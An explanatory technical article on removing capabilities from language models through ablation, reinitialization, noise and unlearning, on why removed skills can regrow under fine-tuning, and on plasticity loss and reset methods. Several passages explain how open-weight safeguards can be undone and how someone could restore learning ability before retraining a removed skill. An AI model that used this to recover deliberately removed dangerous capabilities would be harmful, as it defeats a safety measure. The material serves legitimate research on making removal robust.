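# Plasticity after capability removal and the risk of regrowth in ablated networks

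## Removing a capability from a network and the ways it could return

Capability removal means deliberately disabling one skill or body of knowledge in a trained neural network while damaging its other abilities as little as possible. Developers consider it for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and for private or copyrighted material that should not have entered the training data. But a network that can still learn can also relearn what was removed. How easily it does so depends on what the removal left in the network and on what the later training contains.

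### Units, weights and training

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with about 100 million weights on two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), half from English documents and half from Korean ones. Suppose its developer wants to remove the model's Korean and keep its English. Korean is then the target capability. A collection of Korean text is the forget set, the data that exercise the capability to be removed, and a collection of English text is the retain set, the data that exercise what should be kept.

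The model consists of units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function σ. Its output, or activation, is h = σ(w · x + b). This activation is then an input to later units, which have their own weights. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The model's Korean vocabulary is stored in these same weights, along with everything else it has learned.

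Training begins with small random weights. The model predicts the next token of a text, and a loss measures its error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights and η is the step size, and repeats this over many batches of text. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to trained weights, usually with a smaller and narrower dataset.

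Training does not assign particular weights to particular languages. A unit that responds to dates or quotations can lower the loss on both English and Korean text, and the network may come to depend on it for both languages. The update rule also does not prevent a removed capability from being learned again. If a step towards Korean is the quickest way to lower the loss, given the current weights and data, gradient descent takes that step even if the developer has just removed the network's Korean.

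### Ways to take the Korean out

Some methods require locating the capability in the network first. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, rank units by their importance on the forget set divided by their importance on the retain set, with a small constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. They usually measure importance as the mean absolute activation. If the goal is to remove Korean and keep English, for example, a unit that is strongly active on Korean and nearly inactive on English ranks high. They then delete the top-ranked units by setting the weights into and out of them to zero.

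Ablation disables units or weights in a network. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, write it as W′ = W ⊙ Φ, where W is a matrix of weights, Φ is a mask of ones and zeros of the same shape, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. It is important to cut both the incoming and outgoing connections of a unit. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) explains that, in a network with one internal dimension per concept, the earlier part of the network must stop producing the signal and the later part must stop using it.

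The developer then chooses whether to keep the mask on during later fine-tuning. This choice doesn't affect the network's outputs until training resumes. If the mask stays on, every zeroed weight remains zero, and Korean can return only through the surviving weights. If the developer applies the mask once and then leaves all the weights trainable, later gradients may also move the zeroed weights away from zero.

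Zeroed weights that remain trainable can be used to learn new tasks. In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) take a network trained on one image task, zero the weights with the smallest magnitudes, and retrain the rest to recover the lost accuracy. They then freeze the surviving weights and let the zeroed ones "come back from zero" to learn another task. A developer who ablates Korean units and continues training also frees capacity, but may not want the network to use it.

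Reinitialization replaces the chosen weights with new random values instead of zeros. This erases what the units had learned but returns them to roughly their condition before training, when they could learn readily. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, reinitialize little-used units to restore this ability and keep a network learning. Reinitializing units to erase a skill may therefore also make it easier for the network to relearn that skill.

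Adding noise to all the weights removes the need to find the Korean units. Lee and colleagues use the formula θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is a set of random weights, β scales them, and α sets the mixture. The network is unchanged when α = 0 and is a new random network when α and β are both 1. Values of α in between shrink every weight towards zero and add some randomness. This damages English as well as Korean, so further training has to repair the English.

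The remaining approach, and much the most common in research on language models, is unlearning by further training. A simple version minimizes −L_forget + L_retain: gradient descent pushes the loss on Korean text up while it holds the loss on English text down. Other versions push the model's predictions on Korean towards equal probability for every token, or push its internal activations on Korean in a random direction. Such methods adjust a great many weights, often slightly, and empty none of them. If a capability comes back after unlearning of this kind, emptied units cannot be the explanation, because there are none. (Lee and colleagues, among others, argue that these methods mostly suppress a capability and leave it in the weights.)

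### Why a failed test proves little

After any of these operations, the developer will probably test the model on Korean and find that it does badly. The network could still have almost all of the skill despite that result.

Suppose an edit subtracts 20 from the final score of every Korean token and changes nothing else. Because the model exponentiates scores to turn them into probabilities, the odds of a Korean token against an English one would fall by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million. The model would almost never write Korean, and its loss on Korean text would be very high. But the weights that encode Korean words and grammar would be intact, and changing one number would restore the capability. Real removals are messier, but the same reasoning applies. Producing a Korean sentence takes a chain of computations, from recognizing the tokens through representing their meaning to choosing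 the next one, and a break anywhere in the chain ruins the output even if the other steps still work.

A test of output can also miss a skill that the model still uses for other purposes. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore make two separate measurements when they fine-tune an English–French model on English alone. They test whether the model still generates French and whether a French context still helps it predict an English continuation.

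A residual trace is anything that remains in the weights after removal and makes the target capability easier to relearn. The definition refers to later learning because a trace may have no visible effect on any test until training begins. It excludes surviving structure that does not help relearning.

### Plasticity is not memory

Relearning also depends on how well the network learns in general. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) treats plasticity as a model's ability to improve on new data within a fixed training budget. Loss of plasticity is the decline of that ability after long training. Forgetting, the loss of old skills, can occur without loss of plasticity, and vice versa. Researchers in continual learning usually want high plasticity and little forgetting, but find that improving one tends to worsen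 the other. Capability removal instead aims to make a network permanently forget one thing while it goes on learning everything else.

A network with a mask left on may be unable to represent as much as the original, so comparing their plasticity requires a more careful definition. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) separates plasticity from capacity by measuring the share of the achievable improvement that a network makes within its training budget. Let A be the loss on a task before training, B the lowest loss that this network could reach on the task, and C the loss when the budget runs out. The share is (A − C)/(A − B), and plasticity is its average over a range of tasks. Suppose a masked and an unmasked network both start at a loss of 10 on a new language. The masked network could reach 4 at best and gets to 5.5, while the unmasked one could reach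 3 and gets to 4.75. Each makes 75 percent of its possible improvement, so they are equally plastic on this task, although the masked network ends with a higher loss. B is hard to determine for a large network, so researchers tend to use the loss itself or the number of steps needed to reach a fixed score.

Terminology varies across the literature. Lo and colleagues use "neuroplasticity" for a network's recovery of a concept after ablation, which conflates general learning ability with the return of one particular skill. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, use "plasticity collapse" for a model's declining ability to forget on request. They also say that unlearning research had not explored plasticity, which may partly explain why the terms have not been standardized.

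### The model that never had the skill

Saying that Korean comes back "fast" requires a baseline. The original bilingual model can't serve as one because it has nothing to relearn. Comparison with a random network would make relearning look too fast, because that network would have to learn what text is like before it could make progress on Korean.

The standard of comparison is a filtered model, a network of the same design trained from scratch on the same data without the forget data. In the running case it is an English-only model, which Lee and colleagues call the oracle. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to dangerous biology by filtering documents out of the data before training. The filtered model still learns some things that are useful for the missing skill, since English text contains numerals, names and facts about the world that help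 with Korean too. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, call this contribution of the remaining data "corpus support", and a fair comparison has to account for it in both models.

The comparison measures savings, or how much less training a network needs to relearn a lost skill than a network that never had the skill needs to learn it. If the filtered model needs 1,000 steps to reach a given loss on Korean and the ablated model needs 200, the savings are 800 steps, or 80 percent.

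Filtered models take a lot of compute because each one needs a full training run, and they seldom match the unfiltered model in every other respect. Lee and colleagues trained their English-only model on one billion tokens and their bilingual model on two billion. O'Brien and colleagues kept the number of tokens equal by repeating some of the permitted data. A difference in token count could matter if the length of training itself affects how well a network learns.

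### Three possible causes of return

Regrowth is the return of a removed capability during later training, whether or not the training aimed at it. Relearning is the narrower case in which a network reacquires the target capability through training, as when someone fine-tunes the ablated model on Korean text. A capability could return for three different reasons, and each would lead to a different speed of return.

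If the ablated model retains a trace of Korean, it should relearn Korean faster than the filtered model learns it, but have no comparable advantage on a control skill, meaning a new skill of matched difficulty that neither model has been trained on. Another language might serve as the control if the filtered model takes about as long to learn it as to learn Korean. A trace could remain in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. Pochinkov and Schoots leave these unchanged, so a Korean model treated by their method would keep its representations of Korean tokens. A trace could also remain in units that serve both languages, which are not deleted because English depends on them. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* predicts that a removed concept will leave an imprint on the remaining dimensions even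 after its own dimension is removed.

If freed capacity helps a network relearn Korean, the benefit should be less specific to Korean. An empty unit contains no information about Korean, so emptied units should help with Korean and the control skill about equally, and the help should disappear when the mask stays on. The effect may be too small to notice in a network that already had plenty of spare capacity. Freed capacity alone gives no reason for Korean to return before any other skill that would lower the loss as much. Emptied units would tend to regain their old function only if there were a residual trace of Korean around them, such as surviving units that still send them Korean-related signals or later weights still set to use those signals.

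The simplest cause is new training data that reward the capability. Any working language model will learn Korean if fine-tuned on enough of it, including a filtered model that saw no Korean in its earlier training. If this were the whole explanation, the ablated model would need as much training as the filtered one, and there would be no savings. The speed of learning would depend on how much Korean the data contained, not on the network's history. The developer may not intend this, since even a file of customer messages with some Korean scattered through it rewards Korean a little.

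These causes can act together. When someone fine-tunes an ablated model on Korean text, the data push the model to relearn Korean, the remaining trace may speed up relearning, and the emptied units may provide capacity for it. Removal can also damage a network's general ability to learn, which can hide the effect of a trace. Suppose the ablated model relearns Korean in 1,000 steps, the same number the filtered model needs, but takes 2,000 steps to learn a control skill that the filtered model learns in 1,000. The savings on Korean are zero, but the result on the control skill suggests that the ablated model should have needed 2,000 steps for Korean too, so it likely kept a trace of the language.

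If Korean returned after training on new data that contained none, the return would be harder to attribute to reward. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines such a case for unlearned models, in which the fine-tuning set is harmless and shares no examples with the content under test. A model retrained without that content should ideally not recover it from such a set, so if the unlearned model does, the cause is probably in its weights. Shi and colleagues define a related failure, in which forgotten data re-emerge while the model unlearns something else.

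### What depends on the answer

Developers usually keep changing a model after they remove a capability. They may fine-tune it to follow instructions or to handle a client's documents, and a test run before that training does not cover the updated model. If the capability returns, the remedy depends on the cause. When a trace of the capability survived the removal, the developer can remove it more thoroughly. When the capability regrew in the freed capacity, keeping that capacity masked during later training should help, and when the new data reward the capability, the developer can screen the data.

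A developer that releases a model's weights loses most of these options. It can no longer screen the data or keep the mask in place, because whoever downloads the weights can make the zeros trainable again. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone can modify a model with public weights, that nobody can monitor all its uses, and that the developer cannot recall the copies. They accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and conclude that a defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently costly. On that view, the speed of relearning is the measure of safety, and the filtered model shows roughly the most that removal can be expected to achieve.

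## How long training makes networks slower to learn

Long training can leave a network worse at learning than it was when its weights were random. Psychologists working with small neural networks reported the effect around the turn of the century, and machine-learning researchers have studied it closely since about 2020. It complicates any test of capability removal, because a large model has usually trained for a long time before anyone removes anything from it. If such a model is slow to relearn a removed capability, such as Korean, the reason may be its long training rather than the quality of the removal.

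### Measuring the decline

One way to measure loss of plasticity is to train a network on a long sequence of tasks, with the same amount of training on each, and record its accuracy on each one. If the tasks are equally hard and accuracy is lower on the thousandth than on the tenth, the network has lost plasticity. The other way is to use a probe, a task that is not part of the main training. The experimenter periodically copies the network, trains the copy on the probe, records how well it learned, and discards the copy. The tasks in the main training can then vary in difficulty, because the probe stays the same.

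*Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng et al., 2023) expresses the probe method as a formula. Let θₜ be the weights after t steps of the main training, and θₜ* the weights after a further fixed number of steps on a probe task with loss ℓ. Plasticity is P(θₜ) = b − E[ℓ(θₜ*)], where b is the loss of a simple baseline, such as always predicting the mean, and E is an average over many randomly drawn probe tasks. The change since the start of training is P(θₜ) − P(θ₀), in which b cancels out. The paper's probes require the network to fit an essentially arbitrary function of its inputs within 2,000 steps. Earlier knowledge should help little with this, so the score mostly reflects learning ability. With a natural probe, such as a new language, earlier knowledge can speed up learning and hide a decline in plasticity.

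Researchers also use "plasticity" for two different abilities. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) separates the ability to fit new training data from the ability to do well on unseen examples, and cites a case in which networks that started from pretrained weights converged faster but generalized worse. A relearning test that measured performance only on the Korean training text could miss this kind of poor generalization.

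### Thousands of tasks in a row

The best-known demonstration comes from Dohare and colleagues, who used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took 1,000 classes with 700 images each and paired them into tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained a small convolutional network (a common design for images) on 1,200 images for 250 passes and tested it on the other 200. They reset the output layer between tasks but kept the rest of the network's weights. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, an earlier version of the work, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) report that accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network with no hidden layers. With smaller step sizes, accuracy rose at first and then fell.

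Another of their experiments controlled for tasks becoming harder over time. An 18-layer network learned to classify CIFAR-100 images, starting with five classes and adding five at a time until it had all 100. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first, but the older network fell behind after 40 classes and finished with 5 percent lower accuracy. Forgetting does not explain the gap, because the older network kept training on all the old classes.

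The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by trial and error, with a reward for moving forward. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. The friction of the floor had not changed, but the robot's own behaviour had, which changed the data it learned from. On 150 tasks with handwritten digits, whose pixels the researchers shuffled in a new way for each task, networks with 10,000 units per layer lost less plasticity than networks with 100, but still lost some.

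Most of these experiments abruptly replace one task with a largely unrelated one, a harsher change than a language model usually goes through. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the change. They trained networks to memorize random labels for images and, at intervals, randomized some of the labels again. Changing 1 percent of the labels at a time did little harm, but changing 10 percent at a time made the networks' ability to learn decline much faster, even though the total number of changed labels was the same.

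### Which changes in the network cause it

One possible cause is that some of the network's units die. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which outputs a unit's weighted input z if z is positive and zero otherwise. If z is negative for every example in the data, the unit always outputs zero, and the gradient for its incoming weights is zero too. Gradient descent cannot revive such a dead unit unless earlier layers change what it receives. Dohare and colleagues found that up to a quarter of the units died over 800 tasks with shuffled digits.

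A network made up mostly of dead units cannot learn, so dead units can cause a loss of plasticity. But the loss often happens without them. Dohare and colleagues also observed it with leaky ReLU, a variant whose gradient never vanishes completely. Lyle and colleagues describe a less obvious failure, the "zombie" unit. A ReLU unit whose input z is positive for every example passes that input through unchanged. Gradients still flow, but the unit has become linear and adds nothing to the range of functions the network can compute.

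Weights also tend to grow during long training, which can slow learning. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that parts of such a network compute the same function if all their weights are multiplied by a positive constant. Once these weights have doubled, an update of a given size changes them by half as much in relative terms, so learning slows even though the step size is the same. Large weights can also make the loss surface steeper in some directions than in others, so a step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress in the flat ones.

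Experiments support the view that growing weights reduce plasticity, since keeping them small often preserves it. Weight decay does this by shrinking every weight slightly at each step, and L2 regularization has a similar effect by penalizing large weights. With an L2 penalty, Dohare and colleagues' ImageNet network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. On the shuffled digits, however, the penalty stopped the weights from growing but did not fully prevent the decline.

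The evidence on rank is weaker. The effective rank of a layer measures how many independent directions its activations use. It is exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where the pₖ are shares computed from the singular values of the activation matrix and add up to 1. It equals 100 if 100 directions contribute equally and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. Falling rank means that many units duplicate one another. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) reports that dead or duplicate units multiplied and effective rank fell as accuracy dropped, in architectures from simple networks to vision transformers.

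But Dohare and colleagues' results suggest that low effective rank doesn't necessarily cause the loss of plasticity. On the shuffled digits, shrink-and-perturb, which shrinks the weights and adds noise to them, almost eliminated the decline, even though it left the network with a lower effective rank than ordinary training did. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the decline worse, although the rank, the number of dead units and the weight sizes were all about the same as in ordinary training. Something these indicators don't measure must have slowed that network's learning.

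Lyle and colleagues tested the indicators more systematically in 2023. They trained 128 reinforcement-learning agents on variants of an image-classification problem and checked whether each indicator correlated with plasticity in the same direction in every setting. Weight size, the rank of the weights, the rank of the features and the number of inactive units were each associated with higher plasticity in some settings and lower plasticity in others. The researchers treated such a reversal as grounds for ruling out an indicator as a cause. That seems too strong, for a reason given in their 2024 paper. In networks without normalization, growing weights can push units into a state where they pass on no gradient, which stops the weights from growing. The most damaged network may therefore not have the largest weights, even if weight growth caused the damage. The reversals rule out a single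 indicator that explains every case, but different causes could still act in different cases.

The 2024 paper found several such causes by intervening on them separately. They include growing weights, shifts in the inputs that units receive (which produce both dead and zombie units), and, in regression problems, targets with a large average value. Fixing one could leave the others in place. Layer normalization, which standardizes the inputs to each layer's units, combined with a weight penalty made the loss negligible on a range of artificial tasks. (Dohare and colleagues found that a different kind of normalization eventually made matters worse, so the type may matter, and they did not combine theirs with the penalty.)

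The optimizer can also make a network slower to learn. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, scales each step using running averages of past gradients. When the task changes suddenly, these averages are out of date and the steps can be far too large. In one of Lyle and colleagues' experiments, this killed most of a network's units, and adjusting two of Adam's settings prevented it.

Another proposed explanation is a change in the curvature of the loss surface, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Lyle and colleagues found that networks that had lost plasticity made slower progress on probe tasks but did not get stuck at a higher loss, as one would expect if the loss surface had become harder to navigate. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) argues that the network loses directions in which the surface curves. However,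 *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work in which a measure of this loss of curvature could not fully account for learning ability alone. No known measurement of a network's internals can yet replace training the network on a new task and measuring how fast it learns.

### The decline in language models

Until recently there was little direct evidence about language models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. Each language got 5 billion tokens before the next began, and the cycle then repeated with fresh text. At the end of each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which the main training never included. They measured the area under the copy's validation loss curve,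 which is smaller when a model learns faster. They also reset the optimizer at the start of each task, so averages carried over from earlier tasks cannot explain the results.

Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle. The larger ones improved before they declined, presumably because knowledge of other languages helped. The 83-million-parameter model began to decline after its seventh cycle, and the largest model's score improved by more than 1.5 percent before it fell. These effects are small compared with the collapse on ImageNet. Some languages help with Vietnamese more than others, and these differences were often large enough to obscure the effects, so the researchers timed their probes to follow languages that help about equally.

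A power law fitted to the turning points gives T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269, where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a model's size delays the decline by only about 77 percent. The formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Developers do train models for that long; Meta trained its open model Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens. But the 7-billion-parameter estimate extrapolates to more than 20 times the size of the largest model in the fit, and two of the eight models lie well off the fitted line.

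The decline also occurred when the researchers trained their 5-, 12- and 27-million-parameter models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its initial performance after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Abrupt changes may therefore speed up the decline, but ordinary pretraining can also produce it.

None of the suspected causes matched the decline in plasticity across all models. The average weight of the 106-million-parameter model shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while its learning got worse. Dormant units, which the researchers define as those with at most 1 percent of their layer's average activity, became more common in that model and in the 53-million-parameter one. In the 12-million-parameter model, which lost more plasticity than either, the number of dormant units stopped increasing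 after the fifth cycle.

The dormant units were concentrated in particular layers. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 percent of the units in the eighth layer were dormant. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites a study of reinforcement-learning agents with a similar pattern, in which a large share of the dormant units were in a single layer. The average share of dormant units across a network can therefore be modest even when one layer has almost stopped contributing.

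Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that decide which earlier tokens to draw on. They call a head collapsed if it puts nearly all its weight on very few tokens, and lazy if it spreads its weight almost evenly. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter one. Lazy heads increased before plasticity declined in one model and after it declined in another. Nobody has yet shown that repairing such heads restores plasticity, so they are so far only known to accompany its decline.

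Some evidence comes from an intervention in larger models. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) took saved checkpoints of OLMo, a family of open models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training each one on medical abstracts mixed with paragraphs about invented people and things. Later checkpoints learned fewer of the invented facts and forgot more of what they already knew. They also relied on a narrower set of units in their feed-forward layers. When the researchers raised the activity of little-used units, the model learned more and forgot less, but it did not do as well as an earlier checkpoint that used its units equally broadly. This suggests that narrowing use is probably only part of the cause.

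Weight decay seems to help language models too. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning. On the reasoning tasks, the best pretraining weight decay was higher than the usual 0.1. It was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model pretrained on 140. At 0.3, that last model had a slightly worse pretraining loss than at 0.1 (2.621 against 2.609) but did better after fine-tuning.

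Since only the weight decay differed, it must have caused the improvement, but how it did so is less clear. Stronger decay also reduced overfitting, made information in the activations easier to read out, and lowered the rank of some attention matrices by about half. Lower rank again accompanied better learning, although here it was the rank of weights, not of activations. Performance after fine-tuning is a loose measure of plasticity, because it depends on what the model already knew as well as on how well it learns.

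### Overtrained models are also more fragile

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoint was better before fine-tuning, but after both were trained to follow instructions, it scored up to 3 percent lower than the earlier one on a test of instruction-following and about 2 percent lower on standard question-answering benchmarks. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens. Both results agree with the power law of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, who count them as evidence of lost plasticity.

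Another reading is that the longer-trained model changes too easily. Springer and colleagues trained small models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then either added random noise of a fixed size to their weights or fine-tuned them at a fixed step size. Both did more damage the longer a model had trained. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute this fragility to lowering the step size towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle where the loss surface is steeper. In one model, forgetting after fine-tuning rose sharply at the point in pretraining where the step size began to fall. They conclude that overtrained models more readily learn new things and forget old ones, which is close to the opposite of lost plasticity.

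Their experiments cannot settle the matter because they measured the loss on the fine-tuning data, not performance on new examples of the same task. Springer and colleagues did measure performance on new examples, and on some tasks it got worse with longer pretraining, even after they chose the best step size for each model. Probably both things happen. The difference matters for capability removal because a fragile model may lose its Korean easily and still relearn it quickly.

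### What slow relearning can mean

Testing only how fast a model relearns a removed skill can rank removal methods in the wrong order, because a method may also slow learning in general. Suppose a developer tries two methods of removing Korean from a model. The model needs 3,000 steps to relearn Korean after method A and 1,500 after method B. The developer then trains both models on Thai, a control skill that a filtered model learns in the same time as Korean. Model A takes 6,000 steps and model B takes 1,500. Model A relearns Korean in half the time it needs for an equally hard new language, which suggests that some trace of Korean remains. Model B relearns Korean no faster than it learns Thai, so it shows no sign of a trace. Model A was slower to relearn Korean mostly because method A damaged its ability to learn.

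The damage could come from the removal itself or from the training around it. Deleting units immediately increases the number of inactive ones, and repairing the other skills afterwards makes the total training longer. The developer can measure how much learning ability the model has lost by training it on a control skill. Counting inactive units or measuring weights would not show this, because these indicators track learning ability poorly. The developer should also start every model in the comparison with a fresh optimizer, so that outdated averages do not slow some of them down.

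Lost plasticity is unlikely to have distorted Lee and colleagues' comparison of English-only and bilingual models. Training lengths differed, but neither model was trained on more than 2 billion tokens, and the power law implies that decline begins at roughly 270 billion for models of their size. Distortion is more likely with small models that have trained for a very long time, or when a developer removes a capability from a heavily trained model and compares it with a filtered model that has had much less training.

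Slow learning across all tasks gives limited protection against someone who wants the capability back. Lyle and colleagues' networks learned more slowly but did not level off at a higher loss, so retraining could fail in a test with a short training budget but succeed in a longer one. The slowness may also be reversible. Anyone with the weights can try to restore the network's ability to learn before retraining it on Korean, for instance by reinitializing its least-used units.

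## How resetting units or weights restores learning

Replacing trained weights with random ones can restore much of the learning ability that a network loses over long training. Researchers have reset single weights, units, layers and entire networks. Resetting can also remove a capability, so these experiments offer some evidence about how removal might affect later learning. But many of them reset parts that the network barely used, whereas capability removal targets parts that it did use.

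### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues built resets into ordinary training. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, takes the usual gradient step at every update and occasionally replaces the least useful unit in a layer. It scores each unit with a running utility:

u ← ηu + (1 − η) · |h| · Σₖ |wₖ|

Here h is the unit's current output, wₖ is its outgoing weight to unit k in the next layer, and η is 0.99. If a unit has an average absolute output of 0.5 and the absolute values of its outgoing weights add up to 0.2, its utility settles at about 0.1. A unit with an average absolute output of 0.1 and absolute outgoing weights that add up to 5 settles at 0.5, because its larger weights give it more effect on the next layer. The utility of a dead unit decays to zero.

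Each update has four steps:

1. Take a gradient step on all the weights.
2. Add one to the age of every unit and update its utility.
3. In each layer, multiply the number of units older than m updates by a replacement rate ρ, and add the result to a counter.
4. If the counter exceeds one, replace the lowest-utility unit among those old enough. Draw its incoming weights from the distribution used at the start of training, set its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero, and subtract one from the counter.

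The age threshold m protects new units, which the algorithm would otherwise replace again almost at once because they start with zero utility. The threshold was 100 updates on ImageNet and 1,000 on CIFAR-100. Replacement is slow. At the CIFAR-100 replacement rate of 10⁻⁵, a layer of 512 units accumulates 0.00512 replacements per update, or one about every 200 updates.

Because the new unit's outgoing weights are zero, adding it doesn't change the network's output. Each unit in the next layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, so whatever the new unit's output h is, it contributes h × 0 = 0 to every sum. Removing the old unit does change the sums, but only slightly if its utility was low. In the earlier version of the work, Dohare and colleagues reduced this effect by adding the old unit's average contribution to the biases of the units that had received it.

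The new unit can start learning immediately. The gradient for an outgoing weight is the unit's output multiplied by the error signal at the receiving unit, and random incoming weights make the output non-zero for at least some inputs. Once the outgoing weights are no longer zero, gradients reach the incoming weights too. A unit ablated by zeroing both sets of weights is not equivalent to a reset unit because it lacks this initial gradient.

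Continual backpropagation did well on the tasks where ordinary training had lost plasticity. On the ImageNet pairs, its accuracy was higher after 5,000 tasks than at the start, and higher than with an L2 penalty or shrink-and-perturb. On CIFAR-100, it closed the gap with a network trained from scratch. On the shuffled digits, it was the only method tested whose accuracy did not decline, and it worked for a wide range of replacement rates. The simulated ant, whose walking had collapsed under ordinary training, kept improving for all 50 million steps.

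The ant result is weaker evidence for resets than the others because Dohare and colleagues combined continual backpropagation with a small L2 penalty in reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, the performance of continual backpropagation depended heavily on the settings.

### Shrinking every weight and adding noise

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) studied a more ordinary situation, in which a developer has a trained network and receives more data of the same kind. Continuing from the existing weights, known as warm-starting, should save time. They trained an 18-layer network first on half of their training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then on all of them. It reached 51.7 percent accuracy on unseen images, compared with 56.2 percent for a network trained from random weights on all the data. With the Adam optimizer,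 the accuracies were 74.4 and 78.0 percent.

The warm-started and fresh networks fitted the training images equally well, so the warm start had damaged generalization. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to cause some damage. Some step sizes and batch sizes closed the gap in generalization, but with those settings the warm-started network took about as long to train as a fresh one.

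Their solution, shrink-and-perturb, changes every weight once, when the new data arrive:

θ ← λθ + p

The factor λ lies between 0 and 1, and p is random noise with a mean of zero. In practice, Ash and Adams took the noise from a freshly initialized network and scaled it down. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) therefore writes the formula as λθ + γθ_init and treats it as a partial reset. With much stronger noise, the same operation can remove a capability.

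Shrinking alone can lower a network's confidence without changing its predictions. Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by λ multiplies its output by λ, so in a network of L layers with no biases or normalization, multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies the final scores by λᴸ and does not change which score is highest. With three layers and λ = 0.6, the scores shrink to 0.216 of their former size. A class that led another by 10 now leads by 2.16, and the odds in its favour fall from about 22,000 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

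Ash and Adams think the loss of confidence caused by shrinking the weights explains much of the benefit. A warm-started network has almost no error on its old data, so the new data produce much larger gradients and dominate training. Shrinking raises the loss on the old data, which brings the two sets of gradients closer in size.

In the main test of shrink-and-perturb, the researchers gave a network 1,000 more images at a time and trained it to convergence after each addition. With λ = 0.6, the method matched the accuracy of starting afresh each time and trained much faster. Some smaller values of λ gave better accuracy than a fresh start, and training was still faster. The method failed when only part of it was used. With noise but no shrinking, the best accuracy was 54.4 percent after 165 minutes, while a fresh network reached 55.2 percent after 34 minutes. Applying shrink-and-perturb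 to only the last layer was no better than an ordinary warm start.

Dohare and colleagues apply a version of it at every training step. They found that too much noise made the loss of plasticity much worse, and too little had no effect. On CIFAR-100, the method reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. They suggest that continual backpropagation did better because it adds randomness only to units that the network hardly uses.

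### Resetting dormant units, single weights or layers

A simpler test for unused units measures only their activity. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) calls a unit dormant if its average absolute activation is at most a set share of its layer's average, usually 10 percent. Its method, ReDo, gives each dormant unit random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights at regular intervals. The activity measure ignores how much later units depend on a unit, but replacing it with a utility measure from earlier work by Dohare and colleagues gave similar or worse results.

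ReDo gave better scores than weight decay or periodic resets of the next-to-last layer when agents learned to play 17 Atari video games with four times the usual number of gradient updates. In another test, permanently deleting every unit that became dormant did not change the agents' performance, so the benefit of ReDo came from making those units trainable again.

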